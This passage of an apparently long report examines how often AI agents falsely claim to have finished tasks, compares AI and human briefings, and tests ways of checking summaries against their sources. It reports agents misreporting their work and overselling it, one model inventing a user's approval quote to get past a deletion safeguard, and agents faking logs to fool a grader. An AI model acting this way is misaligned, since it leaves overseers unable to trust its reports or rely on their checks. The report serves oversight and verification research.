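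*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the true state of simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly signal when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. These false claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after very little exploration. That conflicts with Greenblatt's impression, although agents could fail less often on easy tasks and still be more likely to miss the failures that occur.

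Users also complain about false reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of agent failures described by users, found 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misreported its actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are false.

### Whether newer models are more honest

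The developers' own figures show large improvements. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, cites a result from Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a test of how honestly models summarised their coding work, Fable 5's summaries were dishonest 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' test, 40 of Fable 5's 100 reports were misleading. The two tests used different tasks and definitions, and a model can become honest about one kind of work but not another. Anthropic's card also covers 886 sessions of internal use. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Mythos 5 sometimes presented guesses as facts in these sessions and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

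Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit covers very long tasks relatively thinly, and Greenblatt saw much of the trouble in those tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Those flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the rate of false reports may have fallen by more or less than half.

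Anthropic's newest model still stops early on some long tasks. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, it may list the remaining work, offer to carry on, or give up over a routine problem such as a timeout. Listing unfinished work is much better than falsely claiming to have completed it. Smyth and colleagues' results don't cover Fable 5.2 or any version of GPT-6, so they can't confirm the improvement.

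Models' ability to recognise tests makes developers' figures harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. Transformer quotes the outside evaluator Apollo making a similar point about GPT-6 Astra, whose low rates of misbehaviour Apollo did not consider substantial evidence either way. Models might report more honestly in a test than at work, but nobody has established by how much.

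### Error, overselling and deception

A false report can be an honest error, as when an agent misreads a result. The agent may also oversell its work because training encouraged it to, without any plan to mislead. Or the report can be deliberate deception, in which the agent tries to bring about an outcome by making a claim that it represents internally as false.

Error certainly accounts for some false reports, perhaps including the one about the database tables. But error alone would sometimes lead agents to undersell good work, and Greenblatt almost never saw an agent volunteer a doubt about its own work. This imbalance is better explained by training that teaches agents to oversell. Wen and colleagues showed that training can have this effect, and OpenAI's account of o3 suggests the same, though Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused the false claims they counted. OpenAI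 also tried to correct the problem in o3 by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models were released later, and their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading 94% of the time.

Evidence of deliberate deception is rarer. During internal use at Anthropic, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before Fable 5.1 could delete something, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found models working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

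In a more serious case, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the evaluator METR, whose findings Smyth and colleagues cite, the agents expected a grader to read their logs and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked actions, which is hard to explain as error.

In both cases the agents were trying to complete a task or pass a test. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception in its monitoring, and Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way. The evidence therefore best supports overselling learned in training as the main problem, along with ordinary error and occasional deception to get a task done. The AI systems in the main version of Christiano's story behave much the same way.

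Tools for detecting deception may miss overselling. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing at catching errors by models that had gone through ordinary RLHF.

### A project dashboard filled in by agents

Suppose the company with forty factories uses AI agents to move each factory's maintenance log to a new system, and the agents also fill in the project dashboard. They finish 36 factories but report 39 as finished, so the dashboard shows 39 in green and one in amber. The operations director will probably spend the meeting on the amber factory, although three of the green ones are also unfinished.

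Having a coordinating agent collect the other agents' reports may not make them more accurate. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents working under it without verifying them. When the researchers required six models to delegate, the agents were more likely to open every file, but they didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete.

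Spot checks work only if there are enough of them. If the director has someone inspect five of the 39 green factories at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three false reports is about 35%. With 20 inspections it rises to 89%. Counting the entries in the old and new systems for all 40 factories would be better, since it takes minutes and doesn't depend on the agents' account. The counts should come from a system that the agents can't alter.

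Some work can't be checked by counting, such as whether the agents merged duplicate entries sensibly. A separate AI checker can help if it has the agents' logs as well as their reports. Yang and colleagues' checker, which looks for known types of false claim, scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. The same underlying model scored about 80% when the researchers gave it the logs and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The easiest check is to ask each agent directly whether it completed every instruction. Greenblatt typically got an honest answer this way.

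The director also needs to be careful about which dashboards to reward. If two suppliers' agents each leave four factories unfinished, but one supplier's agents report all four and the other's report only one, the second supplier looks better and is more likely to keep its contract.

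## AI briefings compared with human staff briefings

An AI agent may report 39 factories as finished after finishing 36, but human project managers also overstate progress. AI-written briefings make oversight riskier only if they fail more often than the staff briefings they replace, or in ways that are harder to catch. The comparison depends on error rates, the writer's motives, the chance of the same mistake reaching every office, whether anyone can question the writer and hold them responsible, and how much work it takes to check the briefing.

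### Error rates on the same documents

In early 2024 ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, had Amazon Web Services test how well Meta's Llama 2 70B model summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Five ASIC staff scored the AI summaries and human-written ones without knowing that AI had written any of them. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024), the human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the AI summaries 35.

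interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at* quotes some of the assessors' complaints. One AI summary opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement. Another offered analysis that wasn't in the submission, where the human writer had simply noted that the submission didn't mention ASIC.

The model was weak even by the standards of the time, the team had spent only a week tuning it, and better models came out during the trial, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The trial also produced a small example of a human briefing that was milder than its source. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told senators that the AI's work "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", but Amazon's draft report, published later, recorded misleading information in some of the summaries. Longo may not have seen that draft, or may have been describing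 the summaries in general.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study in JAMA Internal Medicine, compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo with those by hospital physicians. GPT-4 Turbo read the notes from 100 hospital stays in San Francisco and summarized each stay for the patient's next doctor. Twenty-two physicians rated these summaries and the hospital physicians' originals without knowing which was which. They gave the two sets similar marks for overall quality (3.67 out of 5 for the AI and 3.77 for the physicians) and had no clear preference.

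Fourteen of the reviewers also checked both versions against the notes. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same study, broke the errors down by type:

| Errors per summary | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.82 | 2.91 |

Omissions make up about four-fifths of the AI's extra errors. The difference in hallucinations could be due to chance, and some of the physicians' statements counted as hallucinations may have been true, because a physician can know things about a patient that nobody wrote down. Six of the AI's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm or worse. Five of the AI's six were omissions.

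GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model. The best comparison with newer ones is a reply to Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, who found that people preferred AI summaries to human ones and concluded that most conventional research on summarising was no longer necessary. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five kinds of material:

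- Chinese web novels
- scientific papers, summarised as news for the public
- groups of news articles about the same event
- videos of scientific talks
- EU laws in 24 languages

For each of 1,820 items, three people ranked one human summary and five AI summaries without knowing that any was human. The human summary ranked above each model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the material. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries scored higher for coherence.

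Liu and colleagues suspect that earlier studies favoured AI because raters asked for a single overall preference reward polish. That can't be the whole explanation, since the raters in their own study ranked the human summaries higher overall. Scoring each quality separately may have made those raters look past the polish.

Human summaries had a larger lead over AI summaries when the documents were long. When AI models judged summaries of scientific papers, the gap in informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 for the longest third. The gap may be wider for board packs, which are longer still.

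However, many of these human writers had advantages that office staff lack. The human summaries of the talks were the abstracts of the scientists' own papers, and the human summaries of the laws were official EU ones. Liu and colleagues also recruited 81 people to write 120 new summaries that no model could have seen in training, and gave them up to two hours for each. With these summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five kinds of material. But a safety engineer writing a weekly report may not have two hours, and developers have since released stronger models.

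In the most recent of these tests, careful people still wrote better summaries than AI, as the expert digest writers did in Peters and Chin-Yee's study of summaries that overgeneralise scientific findings. But none of these writers had much reason to mislead the reader.

### Motive

*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) examined how managers of software projects describe their projects' progress. The sample was 56 experienced managers, according to a later article by Keil and others, quoted in Shyam (2014). The managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. So at least 40% of the reports made a project look better than its manager believed it was.

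That percentage doesn't show how large the bias was, and other kinds of staff may be more candid. But it is a poor baseline for AI briefings, and it leaves out honest mistakes. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* models both the manager's misjudgement of a project and the slant the manager then adds. In that model, the size of the slant strongly affects how far the report is from the truth.

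An AI model has no career or department to protect. Star's chief executive kept a warning about the company's largest junket out of the board's papers, and a tool that searched the company's files for the board would have had no such reason to omit it. This is a strong argument for letting AI read records directly, but training can produce habits that closely resemble motives, such as agents overselling their own work.

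The manager who runs the tool may also want a warning left out. Suppose a tool has an independent 20% chance of omitting an awkward warning each time it summarises a report. A manager who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one version without the warning, and every sentence in that version may be accurate. If the manager instead asked an engineer for up to ten drafts until the warning disappeared, the engineer would know what had happened. Having someone else run the tool, or keeping every version, guards against this.

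### The same mistake in every office

Human staff in different offices can also make the same mistake. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements were either overstated or not supported by the intelligence. Analysts had based some assessments on earlier ones without repeating the doubts in them.

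The white paper then removed more of the doubts. The estimate had "We judge that" before its claim that Iraq had continued its weapons of mass destruction programmes, but the white paper dropped those words and stated the claim as fact. The committee concluded that removing such caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

It blamed the faulty judgements partly on groupthink, a shared presumption that Iraq had these weapons. But the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the classified estimate included the bureau's dissent. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the estimate's five-page summary.

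A single AI model can make fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces and still be more dangerous, because it can repeat the same mistake in every report. Suppose a company has forty factories, and each factory's safety engineer has an independent 20% chance of treating near misses as trivial and leaving them out of reports. On average, 32 factories would still report them, so head office would hear about the problem. Now suppose one model writes all forty reports, with only a 5% chance of treating near misses as trivial, but makes the same judgment in every report. There would be a one in twenty chance that head office heard about no near misses at all, whereas with independent engineers that chance is practically zero.

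Real engineers aren't fully independent of one another, since they share training and company habits. Liu and colleagues found that the five models' summaries had a similar style, with a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences than the human ones. But in the financial experiments, summaries by two different models led to different decisions about a quarter of the time, so using different models in different offices should help somewhat.

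Having a different model do the checking should help even more, for the reason shown in the shared-model calculation. In Liu and colleagues' study, the models also judged the summaries. The other four models scored Claude's summaries an average of 0.49 points below the human ones for faithfulness. Including Claude's own scores reduced the gap to 0.26. Because Claude was only one of five judges, it must have rated its own summaries about a point more favourably than the others did.

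### Questioning the author and checking the work

A director can ask the safety engineer how close the operator's hand came to the press. The engineer may know, or can ask the two witnesses. An AI tool can answer questions at any hour, but only from the records it has, and the log doesn't include that distance. Being able to question human staff helps little if decision-makers don't do it. Before the space shuttle Columbia's last re-entry, managers heard a colleague's reassuring summary and could have asked the engineers about the uncertainties it left out.

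Human authors can also be penalised. A court fined two of Star's executives and disqualified them from managing companies, which should make other executives more careful. A model can't be fined or disqualified, so a person has to be responsible for its work. In its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, updated in February 2026, the regulator ASIC promises a designated owner for each use of AI, which gives others someone to call when a tool fails. But the owner of a tool that writes thousands of summaries won't have read the documents behind them, and may be unable to answer questions about a particular summary.

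Checking an AI summary can take longer than writing one by hand. ASIC's assessors thought the AI could create work because staff would have to check its facts. A physician takes 15 to 30 minutes to write a discharge summary, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. The longest sets of notes that Williams and colleagues allowed were 31,000 tokens, or roughly 23,000 words, which would take someone new to the case more than an hour and a half to read.

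The physician treating a patient can check a summary much faster than someone who doesn't know the patient, because the physician already knows most of what should be in it. In the Stanford project, 11 physicians received AI-written drafts each morning for the patients on their own unit. The researchers reported lower burnout scores, but those scores don't measure how many errors the physicians caught.

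The clearest advantage of AI briefings is that they can be checked in bulk. A company could insert the same warning into 500 old reports, have an AI tool summarise them overnight and count how often the warning survives. Testing staff this way would take months, and they would notice. Unlike the tool, they might also resent it and become less cooperative. Carrier Management (2014) describes a study of state government managers who reported to an IT oversight board. The researchers found several cases where bringing in an audit team led to growing distrust and deception in the audited unit.

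### Companies that write for machine readers

People who write source documents can also adapt to an AI reader. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines how American companies did this before ChatGPT. Automated downloads of the companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Investors' software often judged a report's tone by counting its negative words.

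In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. General-purpose lists had also included ordinary accounting terms such as "tax" and "liability". Cao and colleagues found that companies expecting many machine readers then cut their use of words on the new list more than their use of words that only the general lists treated as negative. If these companies had just become more cheerful, both kinds of word should have declined. Cao and colleagues also found that executives at companies with many machine readers sounded more positive and excited to software that analyses speech.

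Cao and the other researchers found that the effect was stronger at companies that needed outside finance or faced less risk of being sued, which is consistent with companies managing their tone deliberately. It doesn't show that they hid any facts. A person who reads "the product did not meet expectations" instead of "the product failed" still learns roughly what happened, but a program that counts the word "failed" would not detect the failure.

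Language models are harder to fool with a synonym, but some companies already draft filings to keep the models from detecting bad news. Companies can test each draft on the leading models before filing it, which they could not do with a human examiner. Writing for AI can also be harmless or useful. Everything-PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) advises companies to use consistent names and describe risks specifically, which would also help human readers.

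Regulators now use AI to read documents too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives about 4,700 filings a day, according to PLANADVISER's *What Can the SEC Do With AI?*, far more than its staff could read closely. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI Strategy Governance and the Discipline of Principles* (2026) lists faster review of disclosures and detection of possible fraud among the purposes of the agency's AI tools. Two years after the trial in which AI performed so badly, Australia's ASIC (2026) plans to adopt generative AI across the agency, partly to inform its decisions.

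Both regulators promise human judgement. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, SEC chair Atkins (2026) said that an algorithm doesn't weigh credibility or assess intent, and that its findings can't be the sole basis for enforcement. In its statement, ASIC promises human review or oversight before any action. These rules protect a company that the AI wrongly flags, but they do much less for investors when the AI wrongly clears a company, because the regulator then takes no action for anyone to review.

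Suppose 47 of the SEC's 4,700 daily filings contain a serious problem, and an AI tool picks out 100 filings for staff to read, including 40 of the 47. The staff would be impressed, since four in ten of the filings they opened would contain something serious, but they would never see the other seven problem filings. If companies learned to word their filings to avoid detection by the tool, it would flag fewer problems, which could look like better behaviour.

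Staff could detect this by also reading 50 randomly chosen unflagged filings a day. Over a year of 250 working days, they would find about 19 of the missed problems, enough to start learning what the tool misses. Regulators also have good reason not to reveal which models they use or how they prompt them. Under its statement, ASIC can already keep some uses of AI in surveillance and enforcement secret, though this makes it harder for outsiders to check the tool.

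### When AI briefings are safer, and when they are more dangerous

AI briefings are most likely to improve oversight where staff have a reason to slant their reports, or where nobody has time to read the records. A model can go through every entry in forty maintenance logs, which no director or engineer will do. But it can still leave things out of its summary. GPT-4 Turbo received all the hospital notes and omitted twice as much as the physicians did. The tool must also work from the original records, because a summary of managers' reports will keep the managers' slant. Someone other than those managers should control the prompt.

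Relying on AI briefings is most dangerous where AI replaces a person who used to read the record. When a staff-written briefing is wrong, someone on staff has usually read the source and might speak up. If AI writes the briefing and everyone at the meeting has read only that, nobody there can notice what is missing. The risk grows if one model serves every office and checks its own work, if the people under scrutiny can practise on it, or if mistakes take years to surface or can't be undone.

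The safest arrangement for the company with forty factories would be to keep the engineers' weekly reports and have AI search the logs for faults that the reports leave out. The operations director could then ask about any fault that appears in only one of the two accounts. Dropping the engineers' reports would save them some work on Fridays, but then nobody who regularly read the log for press 4 would ever have seen the press.

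## Experiments on linking summaries to their sources

If everyone at a meeting has read only an AI briefing, source links let them quickly check it against the original documents. The Home Office left these links out of its asylum tool to keep the pilot simple. Researchers have tested several kinds of link and found that they can make readers much more likely to catch a false statement, if readers use them.

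### Passages, whole documents and explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of helping people check an AI's work. In the study, 162 US adults judged AI-generated claims about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made 30% of the claims false, for example by placing a Scottish study in Alberta.

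Each participant judged 15 answers with one of three kinds of help: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, or an AI's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as true | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
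| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The estimates follow from the averages above them and the 70:30 split between right and wrong answers. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but participants with the AI explanation caught far fewer errors than the other two groups. They also accepted nearly all the right answers, which offset the missed errors in their overall accuracy.

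Overall accuracy would be even more misleading in an office where errors are rarer. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, people with the AI explanation would have scored about 95% while still accepting most of the wrong answers. People with the full article would have scored 90%, and those with the passages 84%.

The experiment's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they used the same model for the answers and the explanations. They also instructed it to justify each answer, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. An AI told to look for errors might have been more useful.

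When an answer drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal, people did best with the full text, though its lead over the passages could be due to chance. A statement in a board paper that a project is on track is more like those answers than like a single detail, such as where a study took place.

Irons and colleagues left out articles for which a participant had barely used the help provided, so their results apply to people who look at the source and don't show how many would do so.

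### Links from single phrases

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) built more precise links. Their software shows a summary next to its source and highlights the matching passage when a reader points at a phrase in the summary. GPT-4 writes the summary, divides it into claims and looks for a source passage to match each one. A false claim either has no link or links to a passage that may contradict it.

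Twenty people with a median age of about 60 used the software to answer questions about patients' medical notes. For half of the questions, GPT-4 had made real errors in the summary. Participants got 12.5% of these questions right (5 out of 40) without links and 70% right with them, and the links cut the time per question from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. When experts had corrected the summaries beforehand, participants scored 75% without links and 90% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

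Participants were about as confident in their answers without the links as with them, even though most of their answers about the faulty summaries were wrong.

The questions were deliberately tricky, and a typical note was only 300 words long. Links can also be wrong. Medical experts judged 129 of 159 completely correct and 12 incorrect, and found minor problems in the rest. Experts took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct one 150-word summary and its links, so few organisations could spare the staff time to do this for every summary.

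In a later project, *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also showed readers the evidence against a claim. A reader who clicks on a claim sees source excerpts that support it and others that contradict it. If an excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can often open the relevant passage in that paper.

Fifteen graduate and medical students spent ten minutes examining a claim with this display and another ten examining a different claim with a chatbot that had the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory. An outside marker, who didn't know which tool they had used, gave the rewritten claims an average grade of 4.0 with the display and 2.9 with the chatbot. One student said that with the chatbot, they had to think of questions from the opposing side themselves. Directors who search their board papers have the same difficulty. These students were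 used to reading research, though, and most directors would have less patience with nested excerpts.

### Making it cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason why passages might work better than explanations. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can trace it in seconds, although finding it might take minutes. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that influenced the prediction, the list doesn't let a person check whether the prediction is right.

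Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation had been enough. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

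Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for about a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people without AI picked the right ingredient to replace 49% of the time, compared with only 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away.

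Three other designs raised this to 27%. In one, people chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they clicked a button to see it. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the increase can't be attributed specifically to deciding first. People who had no AI still scored well above 27%.

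Across all the meals, these designs did no better than showing the suggestion immediately, because the AI was usually right. Participants tended to dislike and distrust the designs that best protected them from the AI's errors, so directors' preferences may be a poor basis for choosing a briefing tool.

### Links that nobody opens

Outside experiments, people rarely click on the sources of an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

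Many of these searches were probably trivial, and a director deciding whether to extend a factory's hours has much more reason to click than someone looking up a recipe. The typical summary was also only 67 words long. Searches that produced AI summaries were more likely to be questions, so the summaries may not have caused all of the difference.

Even people asked to check answers don't click on references much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, but only about 12% of the time. They were mostly satisfied with the answers.

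Warning people that answers are uncertain may not make them check more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw one type of uncertainty display clicked source links for about 32% of questions, less often than the comparison group.

An unopened link can do harm, because it makes an answer look more reliable. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations taken at random from answers to other people's questions.

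Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations were no more persuasive than one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, and Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as a check. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations. This result is based on a small number of answers, but it suggests that even a glance at a source can undo the trust that random citations add.

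Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied a sample of 4,927 people representative of US adults. Links increased participants' trust in AI search results as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid.

The links in real AI answers are often poor too. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations in answers by ten AI models that search the web. In 30.6% of cases, the answer misrepresented the source or made a claim that wasn't in it. The rate ranged from 12% to 45% across models. GPT-4o-mini judged the citations, and its judgments agreed well with those of human checkers on a sample. A tool that links only to a company's own board papers can't cite an unsuitable website, but it can still attach a claim to a passage that doesn't support it.

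*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports more hopeful experiments, in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. The paper adds that useless or broken links would presumably not help. Links are probably worth including if they work and readers open them.

### Why a link can't show what is missing

Links to sources can help readers catch false statements in a summary, but not omissions, because readers can click only on what the summary contains. If a summary falsely states that technicians fitted a new relay to press 4, the link will lead nowhere, or to a report that the spare is on order. But a summary that leaves out the press's failure in March will have no link for that failure.

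A summary can also mislead when its links support every statement in it. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer did praise them, but went on to call the film terrible.

A link to a source sometimes reveals, by accident, what a summary left out. In the ten-line report on the new light curtain, the supplier's promise to equip all forty factories is on line 7, and the tests in which the curtain stopped fast presses too late are on line 8. A director who clicked on the promise would probably see the test results too. In a 500-page board pack, the results could be 300 pages away from the promise.

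Traceable text has a feature that could help readers find omissions. When the reader holds down a key, it highlights every source passage linked to the summary, so any unhighlighted passage is either missing from the summary or unlinked. Kambhamettu and colleagues did not test whether this helps. It might work well for a 300-word note, but with a two-page summary of a 500-page pack, almost all of the source would be unhighlighted.

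A board would need a shorter list, such as every failed test, overdue repair and dissenting opinion that the summary left out, with page numbers in the papers. AI would probably have to compile it, and might overlook the same things the summary did. Even with lists of facts, Fox and colleagues' AI checkers missed most of the clinical notes with omissions.

Comparing summaries by different models can also reveal omissions, as it did with the company filings. The overlap between two summaries gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose one summary mentions 30 genuine warnings, the other mentions 24, and 20 appear in both. The second summary includes two-thirds of the warnings in the first. If it also includes two-thirds of all the warnings in the papers, there are 36 in total. Together the summaries mention 34, so about two are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate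 animal populations. If the two models tend to omit the same kind of warning, the true total will be higher.

### How many originals to read

Reading some of the original records is the most dependable way to find omissions, because it doesn't rely on an AI's judgement of what matters. If 5% of summaries are bad, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains at least one bad summary is

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.95.

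Checking 60 summaries is enough to reveal a problem, but not to estimate accurately how common it is. If the checker finds three bad summaries among the 60, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Estimating a rate near 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 summaries, and estimating it to within one point takes about 1,800.

These figures assume that the checker recognises every bad summary. A checker who misses half of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60, and would need a sample of about 120 to reach 95%.

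At the company with forty factories, one AI summary per factory per month comes to 480 a year, and checking five a month would give a yearly sample of 60. But if two of a month's forty summaries were bad, checking five would find at least one of them only about 24% of the time. Finding no bad summaries in one month is therefore weak evidence that all forty were sound, so the company should combine the results for the whole year.

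Random checks offer poor protection against a single disastrous omission. If one of the 480 summaries leaves out a deadly hazard, a sample of 60 has a one in eight chance of including that summary. When a decision can't be undone, someone should read the original records behind it, whether or not their summaries were sampled.

Before opening the summary, the checker should list what the decision-maker needed to know. Otherwise, the summary could shape the list. Similarly, AI summaries swayed shoppers more when they came before the reviews.

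### A procedure for a board or agency

A board or agency could combine these methods as follows.

| Step | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Put each summary next to its source, with a link from every statement to the passage behind it. | Tested by Kambhamettu and colleagues on short medical notes |
| 2. Give reviewers the passages themselves instead of an AI's explanation of why the summary is right. | Tested by Irons and colleagues on members of the public |
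| 3. Before opening the summary, have each director write down a provisional decision and what would change it. | Partly tested. Buçinca and colleagues tried a similar step with photographs of meals |
| 4. Ask for a list of failed tests, overdue repairs and disagreements that the summary leaves out, with page numbers. | Untested on readers in these studies |
| 5. Have a model from another developer summarise the same papers, and look up the points on which the two summaries differ. | Partly tested, with AI models as the readers |
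| 6. For decisions that can't be undone, have one director read the original papers, and rotate the job. | Untested in these studies. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotation for people who oversee AI agents |
| 7. Check five randomly chosen summaries a month against the originals, and combine the results over a year. | Untested as a routine in these studies, though the arithmetic holds if the choice is random |
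| 8. Record how often directors open the links, and occasionally plant an error in a practice paper to see who notices. | Researchers have used both methods to study readers, but these studies didn't test them as a board routine |

For the light-curtain order, the operations director might write down beforehand that a late stop on any press would rule out the purchase. The director could confirm all three lines of the summary through the source links and still not learn about the late stops. The list of failed tests should include them. If the AI left them off that list too, a colleague who read the plant's ten-line report would find them in about a minute.
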